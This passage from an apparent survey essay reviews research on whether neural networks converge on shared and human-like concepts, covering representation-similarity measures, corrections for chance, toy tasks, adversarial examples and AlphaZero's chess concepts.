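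The agreement is also not always one-to-one. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, expects each concept in one model to match a single concept in the other only when the concepts are well separated, meaning they contribute to clearly different sets of observations. He gives a random walk, in which a walker steps left or right at random at each moment, as a case where one-to-one matching fails. One person can describe the walk by recording the walker's position at a moment near the middle, then at a moment near the middle of each half, and so on down to single steps. Another person can do the same with different moments.

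Both descriptions are good, but their parts don't correspond exactly. Suppose you recorded the position after 500 steps, while the other person recorded it after 480 and 520. Neither of their records matches yours, but from the two together they can predict yours to within about three steps, compared with about 22 for someone who knows only where the walk began. So each of your concepts is nearly a function of a *few* of theirs. Eisenstat expects similar behaviour from a standard model of a magnet near its critical temperature, where patches of aligned atoms occur at every size and there is no natural scale at which to divide them.

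He doesn't yet know how widely the one-to-one results apply, and he is looking for less artificial examples than his current one, in which each observation combines the rolls of several biased dice. Like the translation theorem, condensation compares finished models. It doesn't show which models a learner will end up with.

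## Do trained networks converge with one another?

Researchers can also study convergence by training many networks and comparing them, but this tests convergence only across the ways the networks differ. If two networks have the same design and training data and differ only in their random starting weights, finding the same concepts in both reveals little about whether learners with other senses or goals would form them.

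### Which neighbours do two networks share?

Each layer of a network turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into a long list of numbers, which is the layer's representation of that input. To compare two networks, researchers look at how each relates different inputs. If one network gives a wolf and a dog similar lists, they can check whether the other does too. Comparing the two networks' lists number by number would be pointless, because the lists may have different lengths and the hundredth number in one has no special connection with the hundredth in the other.

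A common score for this is *mutual nearest-neighbour overlap*. For each input, you find its k closest neighbours in each network, count how many the two networks share, and divide by k. The score is the average over all inputs. Suppose network A processes six photographs, network B processes their captions, and k is 2.

| Input | Two closest in network A | Two closest in network B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
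| Wolf | dog, cat | dog, cat | 2 of 2 |
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, sofa | 1 of 2 |
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, sofa | 1 of 2 |
| Sofa | car, lorry | cat, dog | 0 of 2 |
| Car | lorry, sofa | lorry, sofa | 2 of 2 |
| Lorry | car, sofa | car, sofa | 2 of 2 |

These invented networks share 8 of 12 neighbours, an overlap of 0.67. They differ most in where they place the sofa, which is near other large, boxy objects in network A and near the pets that sleep on it in network B.

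The score is less impressive than it looks because each input has only five possible neighbours. If network B's two neighbours had been chosen at random from those five, the expected overlap would still have been 2/5, or 0.4. With n inputs and k neighbours for each, the chance level is k/(n − 1).

Neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs are nearest to each input, not on their exact distances. *Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, is stricter because it uses the similarities between all pairs of inputs, including unrelated ones such as the wolf and the lorry. The maximum score of 1 roughly means that the two networks' similarities match for every pair, apart from an overall change of scale.

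### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The current debate started with *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that networks with different objectives, data and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on the wall. Images and sentences are like the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks increasingly represent the reality that produces them.

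One experiment compared 78 vision networks by finding, for each of 1,000 photographs, the 10 others that each network represented most similarly. Networks that did well on many of 19 image-classification tasks had similar sets of neighbours, while weak networks varied more. The training images differed widely, and some were synthetic, but 60 of the 78 networks were versions of one design, ResNet, trained by similar methods. The experiment is therefore better evidence of convergence across training data than across designs.

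In another experiment, Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision networks and the pictures' captions to language models. They then compared each item's neighbours, the other items that a network represented as most similar to it. Nearly everything about the two groups' training differed, although all the networks were transformers, the design behind most current language models. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision networks.

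The highest overlap was only 0.16, so the networks shared fewer than two of every ten neighbours. Chance would give 10/1,023, or about 0.01, so the agreement is well above chance but far from complete. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or reflects major differences. Some of the gap probably comes from information missing from the captions, because more detailed captions increased the agreement.

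They also reviewed work on *model stitching*, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple learned conversion. If the hybrid still performs well, the second network can use the first one's representation. Stitching comes closer than neighbour overlap to testing for easy translation, the standard used for the gas. Researchers had stitched together networks trained on different sets of images, and had even connected a vision network to a language model with a single linear conversion.

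Huh and colleagues suggested three causes of convergence.

- Task generality: fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few. A network that only has to tell northern cities from southern ones can ignore longitude, but not if it also has to predict time zones.
- Capacity: if there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to get close to it.
- Simplicity: networks tend to find simple solutions, and this tendency may be stronger in larger ones. Otherwise, extra capacity could let each network find its own complicated solution.

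These causes resemble Wentworth's argument that learners need concepts that are both cheap and correct. But Huh and colleagues give a different account of what the shared representation contains. They studied an idealised learner that tells pairs of events that occur close together in time from random pairs. It ends up with a measure of similarity between events a and b equal, up to a constant, to

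log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability of the two events occurring close together. If lightning and thunder each occur in 1% of short periods, and both occur in 0.5%, they coincide 50 times as often as they would by chance, so the learner treats them as very similar. A learner that sees the events and one that reads about them would arrive at the same similarities, provided that each event has its own unique image and its own unique description. Real captions don't meet this condition, as the paper acknowledges.

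This formula describes what happens close together, whereas a natural abstraction holds information about what is far away. The two may be related, but the experiments don't test this, so on their own they show only that the networks agree. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what the networks are converging to, and that measured similarity depends on the inputs as well as the networks.

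### Correcting for chance

Larger networks might also look more alike for purely statistical reasons. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two such reasons in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* and repeated the comparison of images and captions with a correction for both.

One reason is width, the number of values in a representation. Unrelated networks have a chance CKA score of roughly the number of dimensions they effectively use divided by the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated networks would score about 0.1 if each used 100 dimensions and about 0.5 if each used 500. The chance level for neighbour overlap is 0.01 at any width.

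The other reason is that deeper networks had more chances to match by luck, because Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one network with every layer of the other and reported the highest score. If each comparison had a 1% chance of reaching some high score by luck, 100 independent comparisons would have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

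To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that pictures no longer matched their captions, then repeated the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers. Many shuffles show what scores to expect when there is no relationship. Let s be the real score and τ a threshold that shuffled scores exceed only about 5% of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

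(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. A score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125, for example, while a perfect score stays at 1.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it, and they found no systematic increase with model size after the correction. Other measures that compare whole sets of representations also lost most of their trend, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A test with video networks gave a similar pattern, although the smaller video networks showed little alignment however large the language model was.

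Networks agreed on which inputs were near each other, but not on the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods. They named it after Aristotle, Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things.

The main 2024 result still holds after the correction. Huh and colleagues had chosen to measure neighbour overlap partly because CKA showed only a very weak trend in their early tests. But the correction weakens their interpretation, because a complete shared model of reality should also produce matching distances.

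### Has global convergence really disappeared?

In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can hide a trend. The correction uses one threshold for the whole search over layers, and the layers with the highest chance scores largely determine that threshold, even if the best real match is elsewhere.

Suppose a small network has a best score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, which gives a corrected score of 0.22. A larger network has a best score of 0.40, but another of its layers has a high chance level, which raises the threshold to 0.30. Its corrected score is 0.14, so it seems less aligned than the small network. If its threshold had also been 0.10, its corrected score would have been 0.33.

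This seems to happen in practice. For one family of language models, LLaMA-1, the correction turned a rising trend of 0.68 into a falling one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, halfway through the network or at the end, the corrected scores still trended in the original direction. They concluded that global convergence is still an open question, which seems right.

A low CKA score may not mean that networks have different concepts. Suppose the distances between three pairs of inputs are 1, 2 and 3 in one network and 1, 4 and 9 in another. Both networks rank the pairs in the same order, and squaring the first set of distances gives the second, yet CKA can be below 1. Shi and colleagues proved that two common training objectives can produce this kind of difference in a simple model. Such networks could still share an abstraction if the standard is how easily one network's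 representation can be translated into the other's.

The evidence from neighbours also depends on the size of the collection. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke and colleagues (2026) used collections of up to a million images and captions and found that the overlap fell sharply if they kept the number of neighbours fixed. Ten neighbours are about the closest 1% of a collection of 1,024, but only the closest 0.001% of a million. Two networks might both place a photograph of a robin near other small birds but differ in which ten photographs they place closest to it.

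Koepke and colleagues concluded that the shared structure is coarse. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse in overlap to this change of scale, and found that it stays nearly stable if the number of neighbours grows with the collection. Their explanation doesn't remove the limitation, because the networks agree less about the finer distinctions that a large collection tests.

### Seven tasks and a map of cities

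Networks trained on photographs and text differ in too many ways to show what causes convergence. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, used the coordinates of 5,075 real cities to build a small world where these differences were easier to control. Small transformers received only code numbers for the cities and learned to answer geometric questions about them, such as how far apart two cities are or whether two lines between cities cross. There were seven such tasks.

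Park's experiment resembles the one Wentworth proposed for convergence, because the experimenter knows the summary in advance. A city's two coordinates are enough for all seven tasks, but the networks are never given them. Park varied the tasks and the random starting weights, and kept the cities and the network design fixed.

Networks trained on different single tasks arranged the cities in very different ways. The distance task produced thread-like shapes, the angle task produced a surface, and the compass task produced separate fragments. Even two networks trained on the same task could differ substantially. The networks still reached high accuracy on every task except line crossing, which they couldn't learn when it was the only task, so good performance on one task didn't require a shared representation.

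Training on two or three tasks made the networks much more alike, even when they had no tasks in common. Their average CKA reached about 0.85 in most of the layers tested. Since all the networks had the same design, differences in width or depth can't explain the increase. This is good evidence that task generality can cause convergence. But Park calculated every answer from the coordinates, which guaranteed that a small summary useful for every task existed. The study can't show how often such a summary exists elsewhere.

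Park then added 100 imaginary cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis, to test whether a network that had learned all seven tasks could fit new places into its map. Park trained the network further on questions about Atlantis from only one task. When that task was angles, the network could also answer other kinds of question about the new cities, but when it was distances, the network could answer only distance questions about them.

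Adding a second task didn't solve this. Park expected training on two tasks to work at least as well as training on the better one alone, but combinations that included distance often did worse. To find out why, Park fitted a simple formula for reading coordinates from the network's representations of ordinary cities, then applied it to Atlantis. The errors were nearly ten times as large when the training had included distances. When Atlantis was part of the original training, the formula worked as well for it as for any other city, so its location didn't cause the errors.

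Park calls distance a *divergent task* because networks trained on it alone had representations unlike those from other tasks. The proposed explanation is that further training on distances stores the new cities in parts of the representation that the other tasks don't use, but the study doesn't identify the mechanism. The result still matters for the middle version of convergence, which requires that capable learners can acquire new natural concepts when they need them. These networks had converged on similar maps, but whether one could add a city to its map depended on how it learned about the city.

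### Models of molecules and materials

Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, studied 59 models, many of which learn from computed physical quantities instead of captions and photographs. Some take the positions of atoms in space, some take molecules written as strings of letters, and others take protein sequences or structures. The set also included general language models. The models also differed in design, size and training data, but the comparisons used the same molecules, materials or proteins for each model.

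Models that read strings and models that read atomic positions gave small molecules noticeably similar neighbours in their representations. These pairs of models scored higher than the best pairs of vision and language networks, but lower than pairs with the same type of input. The small molecules were close to their most stable shapes, so a string contained most of the information in the atomic positions. This fits the finding that more detailed captions bring language and vision networks closer together.

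Edamadaka and colleagues tested whether better materials models were more alike by measuring how accurately each one predicted the energy of a structure. The more accurate models were more similar to the best one, UMA Medium. But the models in this comparison were less varied than those in the study as a whole, because they all took atomic positions as input and predicted energies. Many of them, including UMA Medium, had also trained on the collection that supplied the test structures.

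Shared training data had a large effect. On familiar materials, two models with different designs but the same training data were more alike than two with the same design but different data. One model, MACE-OFF, predicted the energies of small molecules well even though its representations were unlike those of the other strong models. It did worse than one of those models on a broader set of molecules, which fits a trend of models converging as their general ability improves. But its results on small molecules show that a model can be accurate on a narrow task without the common representation.

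On unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the models made poor predictions and had representations containing very similar information. They seemed to miss the same important features, and models with the same design were now the most alike. Models can therefore have similar representations because they miss the same features, so it helps to measure performance as well as similarity.

### Similar representations, different reasoning?

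In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) asked whether language models that represent a problem similarly also reason about it similarly. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 16 models from eight families. The models differed in size, training data and how they split text into tokens, but all were transformers trained on text.

Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They concluded that the models encode problems in similar ways but process them differently.

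That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The measurements are taken at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, so they don't track any steps of reasoning. Late layers also prepare the next token, and models with different vocabularies might differ there even if they reasoned identically. The paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

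The models were also slightly more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those most got right (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with scores of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed must use similar ones, while other subjects allow more variety. They thought of this explanation after seeing the results and say it needs a separate test.

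They didn't correct CKA for chance the way Gröger and colleagues did, and some of their groups had only about 200 problems, which can inflate the scores. But neighbour overlap showed the same difference between hard and easy problems.

Untrained models with random weights were more similar to one another than trained models were, which is the most awkward result for the Platonic hypothesis. The untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained models, and a neighbour overlap of 0.592, compared with 0.435. Chance can't explain these overlaps, because the expected overlap for five neighbours among 800 problems is below 0.01. Usama and Chang attribute the similarity to the models' common design.

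Some of the similarity may also come from the problems themselves. They came from four collections with different formats, so even an untrained network might group them by length or layout. Shuffling the inputs wouldn't correct for this, because it only removes similarity due to chance. Comparing trained networks with untrained ones is therefore a useful additional check.

Usama and Chang also tested whether models use the information they share. A classifier trained to predict one model's successes from its representations was right 66% of the time on another model, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the relevant part of the representation changed only 1.5% of answers in one test and 5.5% in a larger one. This suggests that a representation can contain information that has little effect on the answer, but the shared information was already weak.

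### Different parts from the same kit

Working out the calculation inside a network is a more direct way to compare mechanisms, though so far it is practical mainly for very simple tasks. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda did this for small networks they had trained to combine two elements of a *group*, a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a clock hand or the ways of rearranging five cards.

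Addition on a clock with 113 hours is the easiest case to follow. Nanda, Chan and others had already found that a network can learn it by turning numbers into angles. To add a and b, the network gives each possible answer c a score based on

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where k is a whole number called the frequency. The score is highest when c is the correct answer. With k = 1, however, an answer that is wrong by one hour still scores 0.998 out of 1, so the network combines several frequencies to make the correct answer stand out.

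There are 56 possible frequencies. Because 113 is prime, renumbering the hours can turn any frequency into any other, so the task doesn't favor any of them. If two networks each used five frequencies selected at random, they would share fewer than one on average.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda tested two network designs on several mathematical groups. The networks seemed to build their solutions from a single mathematical family, of which the clock frequencies are one example. But networks with the same task and design used different members of the family, and learned them in different orders, depending on their random starting weights. They described this as mixed evidence for universality. The result fits the useful version of convergence, in which learners draw on one limited set, and counts against the unique version.

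Later work has questioned their account of the mechanism. Dashiell Stander and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, found that networks that combine rearrangements use a different method, which divides the rearrangements into equal-sized classes. Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, argued that both accounts were incomplete and proposed one that combines them. Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that networks that seem to use different methods for addition on a clock use versions of one abstract algorithm.

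So whether these networks converge depends partly on how detailed the comparison is. This affects anyone who wants to find a concept inside a network. If each network used five of the 56 possible clock frequencies, chosen at random, a tool that searched for one particular frequency would fail on about nine networks in ten, while a tool that could detect any of the 56 would work on all of them.

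## Do trained networks share human concepts?

Two networks can learn the same concepts without those being human concepts, so researchers also compare networks with people directly. This comparison tests human-compatibility and convergence together. If human concepts are summaries of far-away information, and capable networks learn those same summaries, the networks should learn human concepts. A clear mismatch counts against at least one of the two claims, unless the network was too weak or too narrow for convergence to apply.

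A match between human and network concepts is harder to interpret. To find out which claim explains the match, researchers would have to compare both sets of concepts with the summaries themselves, and nobody has a tool that computes those summaries for everyday things. The concepts could also match without either claim being true, if the networks copied human concepts from their training data.

### A canary, a crow and a lemon

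In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and chooses the one least like the other two. The choices show which properties matter to that person. For example, given a canary, a crow and a lemon, someone who notices only whether things are animals and whether they are yellow could pair the canary with the crow because both are animals, or with the lemon because both are yellow. The usual model of this task gives each object a weight for each property. The similarity of two objects is found by multiplying their weights for each property and adding the products. The chance that the person pairs them is proportional to e raised to that similarity.

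If every weight is 1 or 0, the canary has a similarity of 1 to both the crow and the lemon, and the crow and the lemon have a similarity of 0 to each other. This person will reject the lemon 42% of the time, the crow 42% and the canary 16%. A network that ignored colour would reject the lemon 58% of the time and each bird 21%. With enough answers, researchers can infer the properties from the choices.

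Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, did this for people and two models. GPT-3.5 received descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision received pictures. The 1,854 objects can form more than a billion sets of three, and each collection of answers covered about 4.7 million of these, or 0.44%. Du and colleagues described each collection with 66 properties. They chose that number to match earlier work on people, so the shared number isn't evidence that the models and people agree.

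The contents of the properties are better evidence. People and both models had properties related to animals, food, electronics and transport. When Du and colleagues used the properties to sort objects into 18 categories such as animals and vehicles, they got 87% right with the human properties, 83% with GPT-3.5's and 78% with Gemini's, compared with about 10% by chance.

But only people had separate properties for white, red, black, tubular and spherical things. The models had some narrower properties that people lacked, such as those for vegetables, headwear and livestock. People know what a vegetable is, but Du and colleagues suggest that they group vegetables under food when they judge similarity. This fits the useful version of convergence better than the unique one, though with only two models it is hard to say how general the pattern is.

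These comparisons use models' answers, while convergence is a claim about internal representations. Du and colleagues compared the two in models whose internals are public. For Qwen2-VL, which takes both pictures and text, the similarities implied by its odd-one-out answers correlated with the human ones at 0.70, while those computed directly from its representations correlated at only 0.42. For Llama 3.1, which takes only text, the figures were almost equal, at 0.51 and 0.49. A model's answers can therefore match human answers more closely than its representations match human similarities, perhaps because it has learned how people answer such questions.

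*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) found that people's concepts had much the same structure whichever task was used to measure it, while the structure measured in language models varied more from task to task. Testing a model on a single task may therefore make its concepts seem more like people's than they are.

### Why a lizard can resemble a plant

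The previous section described networks that became more alike as they became more capable, but they don't automatically become more like people. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) compared vision networks with 1.46 million human odd-one-out choices. Among networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the training objective affected agreement with people much more than the network's design or size did. Networks trained on pictures with text, or on larger and more varied collections, agreed with people more.

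The study also found that a *linear transformation*, which stretches and mixes the numbers in a representation by fixed amounts, could bring a network's representations much closer to human judgments. Researchers fitted the transformation to some human choices, and it still helped with objects it hadn't been fitted to. This is relevant to the hypothesis because two systems count as having the same summary if one's summary translates easily into the other's. The network already seems to contain much of what people use, but with different weights. However, the transformation was fitted to human choices, so it doesn't show that the network would have singled out those properties without them.

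Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, looked at where humans and networks disagree. They collected new odd-one-out choices involving fine distinctions within a category, boundaries between categories, or very different things, such as a dog, a fish and a chair.

| Type of choice | Agreement among people | Networks before any tuning |
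|---|---|---|
| Category boundaries | 89% | 70% to 94% |
| Fine distinctions | 66% | 46% to 63% |
| Very different things | 62% | 36% to 57% |

Guessing would score 33%, so the weakest network did little better than chance on very different things. One network's representations of lizards were close to those of some plants and fruits because the pictures had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. People group lizards with other animals regardless of colour. Similarly, Gröger and colleagues found that networks agree about close neighbours but not about larger distances.

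Muttenthaler and colleagues then trained the networks to imitate human judgements, which raised their scores on very different things to between 66% and 69%. A network's score can be higher than the rate at which people agree with each other, because the majority's choice counts as the right answer and individuals often disagree with the majority.

The tuned networks also improved on unrelated tasks, doing better in 32 of 40 cases when they had to classify pictures after seeing one labelled example of each class. This is some evidence that human concepts are useful and not just familiar. But people had defined the classes, which included breeds of pet and types of place, so networks whose concepts were closer to people's had an advantage.

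### Compression against meaning

A summary should be short but still informative, and *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models and people make the same compromise between the two. It uses three classic, carefully designed psychological studies from the 1970s in which people judged how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories. For example, a robin is a very typical bird, and a penguin is not.

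Shani and colleagues took each item's representation from more than 40 language models and used a standard clustering program to sort the items into as many groups as people had used. They scored how well these groups matched the human ones, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning identical groups. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, an old model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Even Word2Vec and GloVe, which learn a fixed list of numbers for each word from the words that appear near it, did about as well as modern models.

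The models roughly matched people on which items belong to a category, such as birds, but did much worse on typicality, meaning which birds people consider most birdlike. Shani and colleagues measured how similar each item's representation was to that of its category name and compared the results with people's typicality ratings. For most models the correlation was below 0.2, and BERT reached 0.38.

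The most striking claim is that the models compress better than people do. To test this, Shani and colleagues gave each way of grouping the items a cost:

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance from an item to the centre of its group).

The first term is the mutual information between an item X and its group C. The second measures how spread out the groups are. β was set to 1. Groups that the program found in the models' representations always had a lower total than human categories. Shani and colleagues concluded that models favour statistical efficiency, while people keep richer concepts that help them reason flexibly.

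A small example shows a problem with this comparison. Suppose a model places six animals on a line, with the robin at 1, the sparrow at 2, the bat at 3, the cat at 7, the dog at 8 and the wolf at 9. The clustering program, which looks for the lowest score, will split them into the first three and the last three. That grouping scores 1 bit plus a spread of 0.67, or 1.67. People put the bat with the cat, dog and wolf, which scores 0.92 bits plus a spread of 3.54, or 4.46. The human grouping scores much worse, even though it separates the animals that produce milk from those that don't.

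Human categories lose because the program searches for groups that are compact in the model's own representation, and the cost is lower for groups that are compact there. They would probably have lost even if they summarised the animals themselves very well. Human categories did well in the study of colour words, where the distances matched human vision. Neither result settles whether human concepts are efficient summaries of the world, because the answer depends on whose distances one uses. Shani and colleagues also found no correlation between their cost and the models' scores on a broad test of knowledge, so a low cost doesn't seem to make a model more capable.

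### Elephant skin and invisible patterns

People and networks can give the same answers on ordinary photographs while relying on different features, because things shaped like cats also have fur. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture* (2018), Robert Geirhos and colleagues separated these features by making pictures with the shape of one thing and the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 96% of the time, compared with 22% for a standard network of the period.

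This difference has shrunk. In 2023, Google researchers described a vision model with 22 billion parameters that chose the shape 87% of the time. The convergence claim predicts this for more capable learners, although the larger model was also trained on far more human-labelled pictures.

*Adversarial examples* are a harder problem. These are pictures that someone has altered to make a network misclassify them, usually so slightly that people hardly notice. In the standard test, the attacker can change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, or about 3%, which is enough to make an ordinary network classify a dog as a car with high confidence.

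*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) argues that a network fooled by an adversarial example is not simply making a mistake. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture so that a network took it for another class, chosen at random, and relabelled the picture with that class. Most of the labels now looked wrong to a person. A picture labelled "cat" might plainly show a ship, for example. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It classified 63% of them correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the ten classes.

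The new network can only have learned from patterns that people don't notice, and those patterns also predict what is in ordinary photographs. This is a problem for the unique version of convergence, because it means there is more than one good way to recognize a cat in a picture.

Natural abstractions are supposed to survive noise, but a pattern can survive a lot of natural noise and still be destroyed by a tiny deliberate change. It therefore isn't obvious that the definition rules out these patterns just because an attacker can destroy them. The pictures in this experiment have 3,072 colour values. If a pattern depends on the sum of them all, an attacker who shifts every value by one step in the same direction changes the sum by 3,072. Random shifts of one step up or down mostly cancel, and typically change the sum by about 55.

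People may also be somewhat sensitive to these patterns. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered copies of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People were slightly more likely than chance to choose the copy that had been altered to make a network classify it as a cat, even when neither copy looked anything like one.

### Turning a cloud into a mountain

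Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, suspected that networks differ from people because they get different visual input. People see an object from many distances and angles, with eyes that never stop moving, while a network usually gets one sharp still picture. So Fort and Lakshminarayanan gave their network four versions of each picture at once, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide, each with some noise and a small random shift. They also combined the predictions of several layers, because an attack that makes the final layer classify a dog as a car often leaves earlier layers still classifying it as a dog.

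They reported that the network classified about 72% of pictures correctly under a standard set of attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, and 48% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. They hadn't trained it on any altered pictures. The changes needed to fool it also made sense to people, and *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes two. To turn a cloud into a mountain, the attack added a dark outline and used the white of the cloud as snow. To turn an elephant into a dinosaur, it made the elephant green and added spikes.

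The post concludes that human-like visual concepts are convergent, but only for learners that must give the same answer at different scales. If so, the concept a learner forms of a mountain depends on its design as well as its environment.

That example is now weaker than it looked. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the network with the published code and attacked it again. Standard attacks follow the slope of the network's errors, but the random noise and the method of combining layers had made that slope nearly useless. Zhang and colleagues replaced the combining method with a simple average, found changes to the pictures that fooled this simpler network, and used them on the original. They also averaged over many random versions of each picture. On a sample of 100 test pictures, accuracy under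 attack fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

Some of the successful alterations still made sense to people, such as one that turned a cat into a dog, but others didn't. The multi-resolution training seems to have changed which alterations an ordinary search finds first, without removing the rest. The network's concept of a mountain is closer to ours in only some directions.

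The most reliable defence is still *adversarial training*, which means training on altered pictures with their correct labels. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) reached 74% accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 pictures this way. They estimated that people would get only about 90% of such pictures right, because some alterations change what a tiny picture shows. They also predicted that closing the remaining gap through scale alone would be impractical.

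Adversarially trained networks often rely on features that people recognise. This suggests that a learner that has to cope with small changes to its input will form more human-like concepts. But researchers choose the permitted changes because people ignore them, so adversarial training also gives the network information about human vision.

### Chess concepts for grandmasters

The middle version of convergence requires that machines have human concepts and that people can learn the machines' concepts. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, is a good test case for the second requirement because it learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games.

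Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero's representations for concepts that people might not have. They looked for directions in its internal activity that separated the lines of play it preferred from worse ones. They kept those that seemed rare in human games and that a second network could learn from examples. They then collected chess positions that illustrated each concept.

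Four top grandmasters first chose moves in some of these positions, then studied the moves AlphaZero preferred, and then tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four improved. Schut and colleagues concluded that AlphaZero may have knowledge that people don't yet have but can learn.

This supports the middle version more directly than any comparison of similarities, because one learner seems to have picked up something from another with a very different history. But the study had only four players and no group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. Choosing better moves also doesn't show that a grandmaster represents the concept as AlphaZero does. And the researchers discarded concepts that the second network couldn't learn, which probably removed many of those that people would have found hardest. The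 study shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but the middle version is about nearly all of them.

There is also some evidence that trained networks do share human concepts. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (Thomas McGrath and colleagues, 2022) reported that simple formulas could extract many human chess concepts, such as the balance of material, from AlphaZero's representations, and that this became easier as training went on. AlphaZero can't have copied these concepts from people. But it played the same game as people, with the same aim, and its world contained little else. The result therefore can't show whether learners with different goals would learn the same concepts.

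### A colour wheel learned from text

Unlike AlphaZero, the networks in nearly all the other comparisons learned from human data, so they could have acquired human concepts from the text, labels or photographs.

Text carries a surprising amount of information about human experience. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models how similar various sensations are. The answers reproduced the colour wheel, on which violet lies next to red, even though violet and red light are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, at wavelengths of roughly 400 and 700 nanometres. The wheel closes because of how human eyes and brains process colour. A model that reproduces it would score well on a test of agreement with human concepts, although it has learned something about people rather than about light.

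Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words. Models that had learned only from text matched people on the features of a concept that don't involve the senses or movement, but not on those that do. We would expect this if the models copy what people write down, but convergence also predicts it for a learner without eyes or hands, so the result doesn't decide between the two explanations.

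Copying also explains why Word2Vec did so well. If tracking which words appear together is enough to recover much of the human system of categories, the categories must already be in the text. In 2021, a commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* made a similar point about pictures, arguing that a learner that has to predict a photograph's English caption has to understand the photograph in terms of English concepts, whether or not those are the natural ones. The commenter was optimistic about this because people who only want an AI system to understand human concepts may not care where it got them.

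Labels seem to matter less. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' comparison of very different things, a network trained to predict human labels scored lowest, at 36%, and DINOv2, which was trained without labels, scored highest, at 57%. So at least some agreement with people doesn't depend on labels. But DINOv2 learned from pictures that people took, and its makers selected many of them because they resembled pictures in existing labelled collections. People tend to photograph one whole object, centred and upright, so the photographs already partly divide the world into objects.

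### What would a clean test need?

A clean test would need a learner whose data nobody had written, labelled or framed. The experimenters would independently compute the summaries of its environment, then compare both the learner and people against them. Before looking inside the learner, they would name the human concepts they expected to find. They would test the match with deliberate alterations as well as ordinary examples, and check it against an untrained network, since the previous section showed that untrained networks can resemble one another. They would also need learners with senses and goals unlike ours.

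No study meets all these conditions, but several meet one or two. Emin Orhan and colleagues (2020) trained networks on unlabelled video from cameras that small children wore on their heads. The networks' representations made it fairly easy to tell apart everyday categories of object, although no photographer had chosen the scenes. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2008) compared the brain activity of people and monkeys looking at the same 92 pictures. In both species, the activity separated living from non-living things and faces from bodies. The monkeys can't have learned these divisions from human language.

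| Learner | Human influence it avoids | Human influence or similarity that remains |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Labels and captions | People took and selected the pictures |
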